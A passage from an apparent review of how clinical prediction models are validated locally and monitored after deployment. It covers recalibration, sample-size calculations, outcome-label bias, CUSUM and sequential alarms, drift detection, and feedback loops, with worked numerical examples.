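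### Skin images from new sources

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found the same pattern in diagnosis. They studied four vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible diagnoses. They calibrated the models on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, with a target coverage of 95%. The table gives averages over the four models for a standard conformal method (APS), a method that gives more weight to calibration images similar to the one being classified (LCP-VLM), and their own method (CALCoDe), which adds protection for diagnoses with poor coverage and defers images that look unfamiliar.

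| New images and method | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst diagnosis | Average number of diagnoses in a set | Images deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, APS | 93% | 44% | 5.95 of 7 | none |
| ISIC 2019, LCP-VLM | 97% | 86% | 6.45 of 7 | none |
| ISIC 2019, CALCoDe | 99% | 97% | 6.71 of 7 | 13% |
| PAD-UFES-20, APS | 87% | 70% | 4.40 of 5 | none |
| PAD-UFES-20, LCP-VLM | 100% | 99% | 4.99 of 5 | none |
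| PAD-UFES-20, CALCoDe | 100% | 99% | 4.99 of 5 | 32% |

The standard method came close to its target on the ISIC images overall but missed the worst-covered diagnosis in more than half of cases. Another method, LCP-VLM, met the overall target when used with a model called BiomedCLIP, covering 96.4% of the ISIC images, but it covered only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch of skin that can become cancerous.

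CALCoDe fixed the coverage, but largely by listing almost every diagnosis. On PAD-UFES-20, which contains ordinary clinical photographs instead of magnified skin images, a typical set contained all five possible diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge that adjusting thresholds afterwards cannot recover distinctions that the underlying model does not make. Users can at least tell from the large sets that the model is of little use for these photographs.

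The deferral step is harder to defend. On the same PAD-UFES-20 photographs, CALCoDe deferred 83% of images with BiomedCLIP but only 1% with OpenAI CLIP, so the share deferred depended more on the model than on the patients. Removing the step barely changed coverage, which averaged 99.5% over both collections without it and 99.4% with it.

### Familiar patients whose risk has changed

All of these scores depend on the patient's data and the trained model, so they can respond to an input that looks new, but not to a familiar-looking input whose relation to the outcome has changed.

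Suppose patients with certain test results had a 0.30 risk of death at the source hospitals. At the target hospital, a new treatment that is not among the model's predictors has lowered the risk for such patients to 0.10. All five members of an ensemble still predict 0.30, three times the true risk, and none of the uncertainty scores changes. Total entropy is still 0.88 bits, and disagreement among the members is still zero. The Mahalanobis distance is still small because the test results are ordinary, and the conformal set is the same as before.

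A better uncertainty score would not help, because two patients with identical data get identical scores wherever they are treated. Alarms for drift in the inputs of a whole hospital population have the same limitation. A score may rise if the patients change at the same time, but that change would have raised it even if the risks had stayed the same.

You et al. derive a version of this limit for conformal prediction. When each group of patients has its own threshold, they bound the error in each group's expected coverage by three terms: one for the size of the calibration sample, one for tied scores, and one for the change in the group's prediction errors between the calibration hospitals and the new one. With 999 calibration patients in the group, the term for sample size is 0.001. The third term does not shrink as the sample grows. The new hospital needs its own patients' outcomes to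 measure this term and cannot calculate it from how often measurements are missing.

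## The case for testing each model in each hospital

The surest way to learn how a model performs on a hospital's patients is to run it on them and compare its predictions with their outcomes. Supporters of local validation want every hospital to do this before clinicians start using a model, and periodically afterwards. This takes time and staff, but every other method requires assumptions about how the hospital differs from the places where researchers have tested the model.

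### The proposal to replace external validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object to treating a good result on one or a few outside datasets as proof that a model is safe and reliable. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, but companies then sell the model to many other kinds of hospital.

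Some of a model's predictors describe the patient's body, such as a blood sodium level. Others describe how care is delivered, such as how soon staff order a test. Youssef and colleagues call these operational inputs, and they would want to know how a readmission model that uses them could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. An AUROC from another hospital also cannot show what local staff will do with a model's output. The researchers point out that the model's usefulness depends on this, and that it varies between teams and over time.

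Their alternative comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor and retrain the models they run. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model on current patients without showing anyone the output, fine-tunes it on the data from that period, and tests it again at intervals once it is in use. These tests are still needed after fine-tuning, because the second version of Epic's sepsis model performed quite differently across four health systems that had all fine-tuned it.

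*All models are local* (2023), a longer preprint by the same team, considers a hospital that has no usable data but resembles one where the model has done well. Youssef and colleagues would still want the hospital to test the model locally in a pilot phase, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with the same mix of patients may have very different equipment and routines.

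### What external validation is still needed for

Other researchers accept local testing but do not think it should replace external validation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) agrees that researchers must repeat their tests as populations and care change, but it calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond its development setting. It values tests in several settings because they show which relations between predictors and outcomes are stable, and it warns that validating a tool after deployment brings its own difficulties.

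*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends matching the evidence to the model's intended use. If only one hospital will use a model, tests on that hospital's past and recent patients may establish whether its performance holds up. External validation matters more when a model is intended for other hospitals too. Even for a single hospital, retrospective tests alone should not automatically justify bedside use when the predictions will influence clinical decisions.

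*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an external validation of the Framingham risk score, which estimates cardiovascular risk. Independent researchers tested the score while the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence was recommending it. They found that its risk estimates were systematically wrong and that it had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Without this study, many clinics would have had to discover the fault separately.

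External results cannot settle how a model will perform at a particular hospital, but they can help the hospital decide which model to try. A hospital choosing among a dozen sepsis models can hardly run a trial of each. *All models are local* suggests that external validation may not be necessary, but that does not follow from its argument.

### A local validation, step by step

1. Define the intended use. Staff write down which patients the model will score, at what moment, for which outcome, and what risk will trigger action. They also fix the lowest acceptable performance before they see any results.
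2. Test the model on past records. This is quick and can rule out a poor model, but finished records may contain results that would have arrived too late for a live prediction.
3. Run a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores.
4. Collect outcome labels, including those of patients with low scores. If staff look for sepsis only in the patients the model flagged, they will never find the cases it missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The people who verify the outcomes should not see the scores either.
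5. Estimate discrimination and calibration, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated scores from the same patient.
6. Accept the model, recalibrate it or reject it.

The silent trial most distinguishes this procedure from an ordinary study of old records. *TRIAGE* (2026) explains that test results on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in practice, where information is incomplete and staff work under time pressure. Hiding the predictions also keeps them from changing patients' care and thereby the results used to judge the model. *AI as an intervention* (2025) adds that hiding them makes it safe to expose a model to conditions that differ from its training. A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output.

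There is little agreement on how to run a silent trial. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published trials in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured, and a lack of clear guidelines. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is preparing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, told the eye-care magazine mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

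### Recalibrating the intercept and slope

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without retraining it. The usual formula is

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the risk divided by 1 minus the risk. The intercept *a* raises or lowers everyone's risk. The slope *b* changes how far apart the risks are, and a value below 1 pulls them closer together. The hospital estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients' outcomes, or estimates *a* alone and leaves *b* at 1.

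Suppose a hospital tests a deterioration-risk model on 1,000 patients. The model gives 700 patients a risk of 0.10, and 100 of them deteriorate. It gives the other 300 a risk of 0.80, and 150 of them deteriorate.

| Version | Risk for the 700 | Risk for the 300 | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 310 |
| Intercept recalibrated (a = −0.56) | 0.06 | 0.69 | 250 |
| Intercept and slope recalibrated (a = −0.69, b = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 250 |
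| Observed | 0.14 | 0.50 | 250 |

Changing only the intercept corrects the total but makes the predictions for the 700 patients worse. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 0.10, these patients would now miss treatment, although their actual risk is 0.14. The original model's main fault is that its risks are too extreme, so the slope has to change too. The original odds are 1/9 and 4. A slope of 0.5 takes their square roots, 1/3 and 2, and the new intercept halves these to 1/6 and 1, which correspond to risks of 0.14 and 0.50. The match is exact only because there are two groups and two numbers to adjust, and some error would remain with real patients.

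Recalibration with a positive slope never changes how a model ranks patients, so it cannot fix a model that gives patients with type C sepsis the same low scores as uninfected patients. The hospital would have to retrain or reject such a model.

Recalibrating a model on a small local sample can also make its calibration worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks to measure each model's real calibration error. For models developed on 500 patients, every form of recalibration on 100 local patients made calibration worse. In one scenario the average error rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Recalibrating the intercept and slope on 500 local patients helped a lot when the original model was poor, cutting the error from 0.019 to 0.008 in one case, but it slightly worsened most models developed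 on 3,000 patients. On real data, where the outcome was more common in one population than in another, 500 local patients were enough to correct most of the resulting miscalibration. A hospital should therefore recalibrate only when its test shows clear miscalibration. It then needs to test the recalibrated model on new patients, because the model will look too good on the patients used to recalibrate it.

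### Why the confidence interval works again

The error in a forecast of local performance is the sum of the sampling error and the population gap. When a hospital tests a model on a representative sample of its own patients, the source and target populations are the same, so the gap is zero. The only remaining error is sampling error, which a confidence interval measures.

At the hospital where 70% of septic patients have type B, the published sensitivity of 0.80 was far above the true figure of 0.55. If the hospital ran a silent trial with 250 septic patients and the model found 138 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.61. If the hospital had set 0.70 as its minimum, it could reject the model at this alert threshold with some confidence. If the model found 180 instead, the interval would be 0.66 to 0.78, which includes 0.70, and the hospital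 would need to extend the trial before deciding.

A representative sample of the hospital's patients includes each type of sepsis in roughly its true proportion, so type C patients count towards the result even if no doctor has ever described the type. The sample may still miss a very rare group. Such a group can hardly affect the overall figure, but the model could perform badly for its patients and the overall interval would not show it.

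The interval also goes out of date. If the hospital opens a cancer ward or changes its blood test supplier, the trial patients may no longer represent the current ones. Youssef and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test.

### How many local patients a test needs

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these numbers a starting point at best, because precision also depends on the model and on how its predicted risks are distributed. They recommend choosing a target width for each confidence interval, calculating the sample size needed for each performance measure, and using the largest.

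One example is a British model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with COVID-19, which needed a new test after vaccines arrived. About 43% of patients were expected to deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949, of whom 408 would be expected to deteriorate. In simulations with 949 patients, calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model typically varied by 0.05 to 0.15 at a given predicted risk. With 233 patients, which satisfies the rule of 100, they varied by 0.20 to 0.25. Narrowing the interval for the slope to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients and reduce the variation between curves only a little.

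For a model with a fixed alert threshold, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, rearrange the standard error formula for sensitivity to give the number of patients needed:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × outcome rate)

They generally suggest a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which means a standard error (SE) of about 0.0255. If the expected sensitivity is 0.80 and 5% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 4,900 patients, including 246 with sepsis. Whittle and colleagues expect that the calibration slope will usually require more patients than measures such as sensitivity. For a model that predicts a second blood clot within three years, estimating the slope with an interval 0.2 wide requires 14,250 patients.

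These calculations are designed to ensure precise estimates, but a hospital mainly has to decide whether to use the model. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) start with what earlier studies suggest about the model's performance and the uncertainty around it. They then calculate how much a test of a given size should improve the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. In their COVID-19 example, informing this choice took considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A test of that size may be too small to show whether the risks that doctors quote to patients are accurate.

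### Objections from cost and scale

Local testing is expensive. Someone has to connect the model to live records, verify outcomes and analyse the results, and many hospitals have no statistician to spare. Hundreds of hospitals testing the same product would also repeat much of each other's work.

For small hospitals, the number of patients may be a harder limit than money. Collecting 4,900 patients takes six months at 10,000 admissions a year but nearly five years at 1,000, by which time the first patients may no longer represent the current ones. For rare diseases, even large hospitals cannot collect enough patients. Katz, Suijker and colleagues (2026), in *A validated model for early prediction of group A streptococcal aetiology*, tested a model for necrotising soft tissue infections on 216 patients admitted to 11 Dutch hospitals over five years, or about four per hospital per year. They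 also tried the scheme of Youssef and colleagues, setting aside 30% of these patients, only about 65 people, for fine-tuning.

The usual reply is that hospitals can pool their data. Riley and colleagues suggest combining records across hospitals to reach the required size, and the economics favour it too. In the framework of Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the net gain from testing *N* patients is

M × EVSI(N) − W × N

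where *M* is the number of times clinicians will face the decision, EVSI(*N*) is the expected gain in net benefit per decision from a test of that size, and *W* is the cost of each test patient in the same units. Suppose a test adds 0.002 per decision, the equivalent of two more correctly treated patients in every 1,000. A hospital that makes the decision 1,000 times gains the equivalent of two patients. If the result applies equally well to a network of 50 such hospitals, the same test gains 100.

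But a pooled result describes the network's average, which may not hold for the population of any one member. Pooling is safest among hospitals that share laboratories, equipment and referral patterns, and the network should check how much results vary between its members. A small hospital can also combine its own result with evidence from similar hospitals, as van Leeuwen and colleagues do for models with few validations. Suppose the AUROC averages 0.78 at those hospitals, with a between-hospital standard deviation (tau) of 0.05, and a small local test gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05. The two values get equal weight because their uncertainties are equal. The combined estimate is 0.74, with a standard error of about 0.035 instead of the local test's 0.05.

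Pooling and shared services also partly address the complaint about duplication. An outside testing service could supply the software, outcome definitions and analysis, leaving each hospital to provide patients and labels. Repeated tests are still useful if hospitals publish them, because each new result improves the estimate of tau for the next hospital.

Vendors could obstruct this work by concealing the risk scores behind an alert, or by writing contracts that restrict testing or publication. A hospital can test a model without seeing its code, because Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe a validation sample as a set of pairs, each made up of a predicted risk and an outcome. The hospital does need the stored scores, and the vendor's cooperation to recalibrate them. It has the most power to insist on both before it signs the contract.

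### What regulators require and what they have only proposed

In the United States, recent activity on the real-world performance of medical AI has mostly been consultation. In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure performance after deployment, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance declines. It accepts that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy.

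On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with monitoring after sale among its topics. By November it had received hundreds of comments, and the agency had yet to develop its policy, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA has also given ECRI, a nonprofit that assesses the safety of medical technology, a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. He also urged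 buyers to seek independent assessments and called for suppliers to disclose who was represented in their data, in a format like a nutrition label. The contract does not require anyone to test devices, but it could lead to the shared testing that small hospitals need.

Binding US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports are a poor way to detect a gradual fall in sensitivity, because a missed case of sepsis rarely looks like a device failure. The rules also do not settle how to treat models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models developed and used in academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026).

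Europe has broader duties in force. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on the performance and safety of their devices, including software that qualifies as a medical device, throughout each device's lifetime. In Great Britain, stricter regulations on post-market surveillance took effect on June 16, 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The EU's AI Act adds a monitoring duty for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, but this duty was not yet in force in late 2026. The version adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2027 for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

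Manufacturers bear these surveillance duties and can meet them with data gathered across many customers. The duties do not require each hospital to run a silent trial or calculate a local confidence interval. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, observes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use, and argues that patients will benefit only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

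## What monitoring in use must supply

A local test measures how a model performs on a hospital's patients at the time. Afterwards the patients, equipment and treatments keep changing, and clinicians begin to act on the predictions, so monitoring has to supply evidence about this later period. It needs a record of every patient the model scores, outcome labels for a known sample of them, separate results for subgroups, a rule for raising an alarm, and a person with the authority to suspend the model.

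Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. When clinicians do check a model, they often do so by hand, at irregular intervals and using average figures.

### Records and outcome labels

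The record should cover every patient the model was meant for, including any it failed to score. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways in which a record becomes unrepresentative. For example, clinicians may run a model only on difficult cases, or on outpatients when its developers intended it for inpatients. For each patient, the hospital needs to record the score, the time, the model version, the main inputs, whether anyone saw an alert, and what treatment followed. Without the last two, nobody can later tell whether a predicted event didn't happen because the prediction was wrong or because treatment prevented it.

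Outcome labels are harder to collect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the model flags 35 of them, a sensitivity of 0.70. Staff investigate every flagged patient but only one in five of the others, so they find 3 of the 15 missed cases. The model now appears to have found 35 of 38 cases, a sensitivity of 0.92. Statisticians call this verification bias. If staff picked the one in five at random, the hospital can correct the bias by counting each missed case they found five times, which gives 35/(35 + 15) = 0.70. If doctors chose whom to investigate, the hospital doesn't know how many times to count each one.

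The error can be large in real data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a 2026 study, describes three models that read electrocardiograms. Their AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had cardiac catheterization, an invasive heart examination, within ten days. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than random scores. The outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow for the first group and a major cardiac event within 30 days for the second, which may explain part of the gap. But all three models also ranked patients in the second group worse than chance for death within 30 days. A hospital that collected labels only from catheterized patients would not detect this failure.

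Testing on patients with known outcomes can also fail to reveal differences between models. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied predictions of recovery for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Models that performed similarly on patients with known outcomes gave drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

Analysts can try to correct for clinicians' choices about whom to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this with eICU data, where an outcome such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, is visible only if a clinician ordered the test. The paper corrects for test ordering and for differences between hospitals at the same time, and finds that correcting for only one can misstate performance. Such methods have to model how clinicians decided whom to test. A random audit doesn't need this model,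 because the hospital itself sets each patient's probability of being tested.

Some specialties have substitutes that are easier to obtain than labels. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from such reports, and warns that the extracted labels may be wrong too. Reports are also a weak check on missed disease, because a radiologist can overlook the same fracture as the model or may agree with the model after seeing its output.

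### How long it takes to notice a fall

Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from *p*₀ = 0.80 to *p*₁ = 0.70. A hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of septic patients it needs is

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The multiplier 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. The numerator is (0.658 + 0.386)², or about 1.09, and dividing by 0.01 gives 109 septic patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the model has to score about 2,200 patients, which takes 11 weeks at 200 a week.

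This assumes that staff verify the outcome of every patient. If the model flags 30 patients a week, staff also have to review the records of 170 unflagged patients. The table shows roughly how much longer detection takes if they review only a random share of the unflagged patients.

| Fall in sensitivity | All 170 reviewed | Half reviewed (85 a week) | One fifth reviewed (34 a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
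| 0.80 to 0.60 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 11 weeks | 19 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 42 weeks | 75 weeks | 173 weeks |

A small audit can therefore detect a sharp drop in performance but is almost useless for detecting a slow decline. Staff can learn more from the same effort by reviewing more patients who scored just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common. The correction still works as long as every unflagged patient has a known chance of selection.

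The hospital must also wait for the outcomes. Sepsis usually becomes clear within days, but a model like CRASH predicts an outcome at six months. With the same numbers of patients, the hospital would detect a fall in such a model's sensitivity about 37 weeks after it began, when the model had scored some 7,400 more people.

Averages can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose a group supplies one of the ten septic patients each week, and the model's sensitivity for that group falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Overall sensitivity falls only to 0.76, which would take more than a year to detect. The hospital would detect the problem much sooner by monitoring the group separately. After ten weeks, an alarm triggered when the model finds five or fewer of the group's ten septic patients would have an 83% chance of detecting the fall and a 3% chance of being raised falsely.

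This works only if the hospital has defined the group in advance. Feng and colleagues point out in their 2023 simulations that the power of subgroup monitoring depends on how far the chosen groups overlap with the affected patients. Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

### Alarms that allow for repeated testing

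Weekly testing causes the same problem. If a hospital tests every week at the 5% level and the tests are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each test reuses all the earlier patients, the tests are not independent and the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test assumes the analyst fixed the sample size before looking at the data.

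The hospital could keep the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5% by raising an alarm only when the model finds three or fewer of the week's ten septic patients. At a sensitivity of 0.70, that would happen about once in 94 weeks. This stricter test is slow because it uses only one week's results at a time.

A control chart keeps that evidence by plotting a running statistic and raising an alarm when it crosses a control limit. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a common type. For the sepsis model, staff could add 3 points for every septic patient it misses and subtract 1 for every one it finds, never letting the total go below zero. The total tends to fall by 0.2 points per septic patient at a sensitivity of 0.80 and rise by 0.2 at a sensitivity of 0.70.

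With a limit of 35 points and ten septic patients a week, this chart raises a false alarm about once in ten years. It detects a fall to 0.70 after 142 septic patients on average, or about 14 weeks, and a fall to 0.55 after 43, or just over four weeks. The single test with 109 patients detects the fall to 0.70 slightly faster, but the hospital can use it only once.

The limit can also change over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulate how the chart would look if performance had not changed, and set each new limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at a chosen level, such as 10%. In their experiments, the false alarm rate exceeded 10% when they had data on too few patients from before monitoring began, because this left the model's normal performance uncertain.

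Some sequential tests have no end date. In one such test, a score starts at 1, and staff multiply it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 when the model finds a septic patient and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 when it misses one. If the model's sensitivity is 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a theorem in probability, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the hospital continues the test.

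This simple version can be slow to detect a decline that follows a long period of good performance. While sensitivity stays at 0.80, the score usually shrinks towards zero, although rare large values keep its average at 1. If sensitivity then falls to 0.70 after a year, the score typically needs nearly 600 more septic patients to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this because its running total cannot fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* proposes a calibration monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

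No alarm threshold avoids the trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three thresholds in 48 runs with clinical risk models and declined to recommend a default. The strictest gave no false alarms in one group of patients, but a strict threshold leaves a degraded model in use for longer. *KAISEN* therefore advises hospitals to set an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, using data from their own patients. Dolin and colleagues also advise setting the smallest decline that matters clinically, so that a large hospital does not raise alarms over trivial changes.

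### Alarms on changed inputs and outputs

A hospital can see a model's inputs and predictions long before the outcomes arrive. A drift alarm compares recent patients with an earlier reference group and goes off if they differ by more than chance would explain. It may track patients' ages, the share of missing tests or the average predicted risk. Unlike patient-level novelty scores, it can detect a change in a population even when each patient looks ordinary. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays that combines data about each examination with the model's probabilities and a compressed version of the image.

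Input drift does not always affect performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. Their detector combined image features with a model's predictions for 14 findings. It picked up the first wave after a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

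Their detector was also much more sensitive to some changes than others. In simulations, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 or over. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected no increase of any size they tried. A small radiology department may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so its drift alarm could be slower than an audit of outcomes.

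In other hospital data, inputs and performance changed together. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the numbers of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (a blood test for clots) changed. The study's shift detector picked up both changes, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But the detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test.

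The detector found a shift when a model was moved from community to academic hospitals. For patients aged 65 or over, the AUROC fell by 0.05. For younger patients, whether performance had declined depended on the measure. Their AUROC rose by 0.07, but another measure, which depends on the share of flagged patients who die, fell by 0.26.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) also found a link between changes in input data and changes in model performance, using records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Both the input data and the performance of models predicting death in hospital split into periods before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes. The association was statistically significant, but it is based on 12 yearly batches and essentially one event. The models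 also used the diagnosis codes as inputs, so a new coding system was especially likely to affect them.

These studies support using a drift alarm as a reason to collect labels sooner. Kore and colleagues recommend this where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model still performs well, because a new treatment can change patients' risks without changing any of the model's inputs.

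### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled patients

Some methods estimate the model's performance before any local outcomes are known. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues uses labelled source patients to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right for 800 of 1,000 source patients, the analyst finds the threshold that exactly 800 of the predictions exceed, say 0.65. If 700 of 1,000 unlabelled patients at a new hospital have predictions with confidence above 0.65, the estimated accuracy there is 70%.

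In tests on standard image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it assumes that the model's confidence relates to correctness in much the same way at the new hospital, and Garg and colleagues also showed that no such method can work under every kind of shift.

*Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) tested it on medical images. The table gives its average error, in percentage points, over five training runs of one type of network, with and without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling uses labelled source data to correct overconfident probabilities. For comparison, the table also gives the error from assuming that accuracy has not changed.

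| Task and change | True accuracy | Assuming no change | Threshold method, scaled | Threshold method, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density, new scanner | 70% to 58% | 12 | 4.8 | 26.8 |
| Breast density, new institution | 67% to 52% | 15 | 9.6 | 35.8 |
| Skin disease, new image atlas | 37% to 51% | 14 | 2.2 | 35.9 |
| Cancer spread in tissue, new hospital | 99% to 85% | 14 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

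In every row, the method with scaling was better than assuming no change, although an error of 8 or 10 points could still hide most of a serious decline. Without scaling, it was worse in three of the four rows. Lu and colleagues expect that most commercial products will not give users the raw outputs that scaling requires, so hospitals may have only the less reliable version.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare diseases. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this with MOVAL, a tool that corrects the model's confidence separately for each class. It does this because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. MOVAL can then estimate sensitivity, precision and AUROC from the corrected probabilities.

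For example, if the corrected risks of 1,000 unlabelled patients add up to 50 expected cases, and the flagged patients' risks account for 38 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 38/50 = 0.76. Across six tasks with 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced estimation error compared with the best existing methods, by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation.

Li and colleagues focus on changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or protocol. Their method is less suited to a change in the disease or its treatment. If a model gives near-zero risks to patients with type C sepsis, those patients add almost nothing to the 50 expected cases, so the estimated sensitivity stays high even though the model misses them. These estimates can help a hospital decide where to collect labels first, but they cannot replace the labels.

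### When the model changes its own labels

Even complete outcome data can mislead once clinicians act on a model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that, conversely, a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond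 better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most go untreated and die sooner, as the model predicted.

The following table gives invented numbers for both situations, each with 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. In the first, early treatment lowers the rate of septic shock in the high-risk group from 50% to 20%, while the rate in the low-risk group stays at 10%. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival falls from 50% to 30% for patients with fast-growing tumours and stays at 70% for those with slow-growing ones.

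| Use of the model | Effect on patients | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early treatment for patients at high risk of septic shock | 30 fewer cases of shock | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| No radiotherapy for patients with fast-growing tumours | 20 more deaths | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Monitoring only the AUROC would trigger an alarm for the helpful model but not for the harmful one. Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not affected outcomes, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because the changes made no difference.

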